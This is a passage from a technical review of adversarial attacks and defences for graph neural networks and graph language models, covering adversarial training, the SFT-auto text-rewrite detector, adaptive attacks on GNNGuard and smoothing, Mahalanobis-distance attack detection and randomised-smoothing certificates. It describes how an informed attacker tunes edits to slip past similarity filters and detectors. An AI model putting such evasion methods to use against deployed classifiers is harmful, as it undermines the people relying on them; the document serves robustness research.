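$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat G\in\mathcal S(G)}\ \frac{1}{|V_l|}\sum_{i\in V_l}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G,i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal S(G)$ contains every permitted edit of the graph $G$, $V_l$ is the set of labelled nodes and $\ell$ is the loss on one node. At each step, the developer searches for the most harmful edit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The search is only approximate, so the model learns to resist the edits that the search finds. Much of the gain in earlier studies came from self-training instead, as Gosch and colleagues showed.

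Making random changes during training takes less computation, but its effect varies. NoisyGCN, which adds random noise, scored 73.6% on Cora after Lei and colleagues' edge attack, close to the plain GCN's 73.3%. GRAND, which blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes and trains the model to keep its answers consistent, did much better, with 79.9% on Cora and 71.9% on WikiCS. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than the GCN's on both datasets. Both datasets used RoBERTa features.

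Training GraphLLMs with random false neighbours also had mixed results. It raised LLaGA's accuracy under attack from 67.0% to 75.0% on WikiCS but lowered SFT-neighbor's from 82.4% to 79.5% on Cora.

### Detecting rewritten text and recovering

A filter that relies on a node's own text fails when the attacker rewrites that text. Lei and colleagues found that filtering neighbours by similarity helped SFT-neighbor against edge edits but lowered its accuracy on Cora from 75.7% to 53.4% when the attacker rewrote text. Telling the model in its prompt to use neighbours only when they were similar to the node or to one another changed little.

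Their more successful method, SFT-auto, trains the language model to recognise a text that does not belong. Some training nodes receive a text from another class and the label "text_attacked". The model also practises classifying those nodes from their neighbours alone. When it classifies a new node, SFT-auto takes these steps:

1. Ask the language model for the node's class, with "text_attacked" as an extra option.
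2. If the model chooses that option, ask again with only the neighbours' texts.
3. Otherwise, check whether at least half of the neighbours have a similarity below 0.5 to the node. If so, drop the dissimilar ones.
4. Ignore any neighbours whose own text the model has flagged, and classify the node from what remains.

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on clean data, after edge edits and after text rewriting.

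| Dataset | SFT-neighbor (%) | SFT-auto (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.3 / 82.4 / 75.7 | 83.3 / 82.6 / 76.8 |
| CiteSeer | 76.2 / 71.5 / 43.8 | 74.6 / 74.2 / 65.4 |
| PubMed | 95.1 / 94.7 / 72.3 | 94.7 / 92.3 / 77.9 |
| WikiCS | 87.8 / 86.0 / 51.5 | 86.4 / 84.1 / 77.8 |
| Photo | 87.5 / 81.7 / 63.8 | 84.6 / 84.0 / 78.0 |

On the eight datasets tested with both attacks, SFT-auto's mean relative loss was 1% for edge edits and 10% for text rewriting. The losses were 4% and 23%, respectively, for SFT-neighbor, and 22% and 10% for the plain GCN. In these tests, SFT-auto largely avoids the trade-off between robustness to text attacks and robustness to edge attacks. It reduces clean accuracy by five points on Cora and six on Computer, and at most doubles the number of times the language model runs. Replacing the language model with a GCN failed because the GCN was far worse at detecting rewritten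 texts.

The test favours SFT-auto because its training examples closely resemble the attack, since both replace a node's text with text from another class. Lei and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows how SFT-auto works. Such an attacker could change both the text and the links to suggest the same wrong class, as BadGraph does, so that the new text seems to fit the node's neighbours. Or the attacker could make the text just odd enough for the model to flag, so that SFT-auto would ignore it and rely on neighbours the attacker had chosen.

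### Attackers who know the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of seven popular defences, including GNNGuard and GRAND. Against these attacks, most of the defences were no better, or only marginally better, than an undefended network.

Lei and colleagues followed this work with an attack on GNNGuard that edits only edges between nodes whose similarity exceeds a chosen limit. They tried limits of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a budget of 20% of the edges. GNNGuard's accuracy was lowest when the attacker's limit was close to GNNGuard's own threshold and higher on either side.

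A simple example shows why. Suppose vectors lie in a plane, with class A at 0 degrees, class B at 90 and the boundary at 45. A node and its two neighbours are all at 0 degrees. Three false neighbours at 120 degrees would move the average across the boundary, but their cosine similarity to the node is −0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes them. False neighbours at 60 degrees just pass the filter, but the attacker needs nine of them to move the average across the boundary. False neighbours within 45 degrees can't do so, however many the attacker adds. The most harmful limit is therefore the one that just lets false neighbours past the filter. Lei and colleagues reverse the reasons, saying that edits are weak at low limits and filtering is effective at high ones, but that does not fit how the filter works.

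Knowing the defence helps this attacker, but the edits between similar nodes that worked best against GNNGuard were usually weaker against other defences. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place therefore has to compromise. The exception was PubMed, where most papers are about equally similar to one another and a similarity limit of 0.5 made the attack stronger against every model.

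In a weaker test of RUNG, Lei and colleagues changed the encoder they used to design the attack, and RUNG's accuracy on WikiCS with RoBERTa features stayed between 82.4% and 82.7%. However, they still designed the edits on a GCN. An attacker who used RUNG itself could look for neighbours similar enough that RUNG would still give them some weight, so the 75% on WikiCS with word counts is not a worst case either.

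Kumar and Mishra tested defences for foundation models against attackers who knew about the defences and attackers who didn't. For GraphAny, both the attacks and the defences targeted the distances between the model's five predictions. The best defence was standardisation, which rescales these distances to a common mean and spread. Another defence, smoothing, adds random noise to the distances and combines the answers from many noisy copies.

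| Model and defence | Loss without defence | Loss, unaware attacker | Loss, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny, standardisation | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| GraphAny, smoothing | 38% | 19% | 31% |
| GFT, standardisation | 49% | 51% | 67% |
| GFT, smoothing | 49% | 68% | 72% |

Standardisation is a simple formula, so the informed attacker includes it when computing the gradient, which restores the attack's full effect. Against smoothing, the attacker averages the gradient over 32 noisy copies. On GFT, both defences do harm even when the attacker is unaware of them, because they can move a vector to a different codebook entry.

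These are internal edits, and the GraphAny attack is smaller than the feature attack that removed up to 98% of GraphAny's accuracy. That feature attack hardly works through the distances, so standardising them would probably do little to stop it.

Kumar and Mishra also reduced GFT's reliance on its codebook, which lowered the loss from 49% to 32%. An informed attacker raised the loss to 77%, with or without this change, so the change gave no protection against that attacker but did not make GFT more fragile. Kumar and Mishra conclude that the loss rose above the undefended level, but they are comparing it with the 49% loss under the weaker attack.

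### Detecting an attack from internal vectors

A defender who cannot prevent an error may still be able to flag it. Kumar and Mishra measure how far a node's internal vector $z$ lies from those of clean nodes, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the clean vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary in each direction. Suppose clean vectors have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A displacement of 0.5 from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 along the first axis, which is ordinary, but a distance of 5 along the second.

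Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked vector as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The effective dimension in the table is roughly the number of directions in which clean vectors vary substantially.

| Model | Effective dimension | AUC | Attacks caught when 5% of clean inputs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 100% |
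| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 8% |

Most of the harmful displacements are easy to detect when clean vectors vary in only a few directions. ZeroG's text vectors vary in many, so an attacker can easily find a harmful displacement that looks normal. Attacks on OpenGraph and AnyGraph are also hard to detect, with best scores of 0.72 and 0.67.

A detector that catches every attack can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks and the detector also flags 5% of clean inputs, it flags 100 attacks and 495 clean inputs, so only about one in six flagged inputs is an attack.

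An attacker who knows about the defence can add a penalty for moving away from the clean vectors. Kumar and Mishra varied the strength of this penalty and used a test that also flags vectors that look too typical.

| Penalty on GraphAny | Loss | AUC | Penalty on GFT | Loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1.00 | None | 48% | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 12% | 0.54 | 0.05 | 58% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.2 | 38% | 0.88 |
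| 0.02 | 3% | 0.72 | 1 | 23% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.75 | 5 | 18% | 0.88 |

On GraphAny, hiding the attack reduces its damage by two thirds. On GFT, the smallest penalty made the attack both more harmful and harder to detect. Kumar and Mishra conclude that no setting gives a strong attack that escapes detection, but an AUC of 0.87 is not very reassuring. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked vectors followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with that AUC would miss about half of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

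For ZeroG, the AUC rises to 0.92 when the attacker adds the penalty, because the penalty makes the vectors too typical. An attacker would leave the penalty out, so the relevant AUC is 0.66. All of these detectors were tested on internal edits, and they may perform differently against edited words, features or links.

### Certificates

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no edit within a given budget can change a particular prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. The accuracy under the worst possible attack within the budget lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

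Randomised smoothing produces certificates for almost any model. The defender makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small edit cannot overturn it. For graphs, the noise randomly adds and removes links. Adding and removing them at the same rate would ruin a sparse graph, since adding 1% of Cora's missing links would create about 36,600 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses separate probabilities for adding a missing link, $p_+$, and deleting an existing one, $p_-$.

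Suppose $p_+$ is 0.01 and $p_-$ is 0.6, and 95% of the noisy copies of the clean graph vote for the right class. An attacker now adds one link. The noise deletes it from 60% of the copies, and those look just like the 99% of clean copies in which the noise had not added that link. At least 95/99 of such copies, or 96%, vote correctly in the worst case. Even if every copy that contains the false link votes wrongly, the right class keeps

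$$0.6\times\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx 0.576$$

of the vote and still wins. A certificate against one added link requires 82.5% of the clean vote, and one against two requires 98.6%. In practice, the defender estimates these shares from a sample and has to allow for sampling error. Stronger noise makes it easier to outvote false links, but it also destroys more of the genuine ones, which lowers clean accuracy.

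On Cora, Kumar and Mishra apply smoothing to GFT's internal vectors instead of its inputs. The noise displaces these vectors randomly, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the right class gets a share $p$ of the vote, no displacement shorter than the radius $\sigma\,\Phi_N^{-1}(p)$ can change the result. $\Phi_N^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 99% of the vote, the radius is 0.58.

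| Noise $\sigma$ | Share of predictions with a certificate | Certified accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.5% | 77.2% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 88.6% | 73.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 65.1% | 0.63 |

A certified accuracy of 73.9% is close to GFT's clean accuracy of 78.5%, but it applies only when vectors move no further than each node's radius. The attacks on GFT in the defence tests moved vectors by up to 4, about seven times the median radius, so they could still severely reduce accuracy.

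A radius around an internal vector also gives no guarantee about inputs without a known limit on how far an input edit can move that vector. A radius of 0.58 would protect against five false links if each could move the vector by at most 0.1, but not against even one edit if a single link or reworded sentence could move it by 1. Kumar and Mishra explain that GFT has no such limit, because its codebook can turn a tiny change into a jump from one entry to another.
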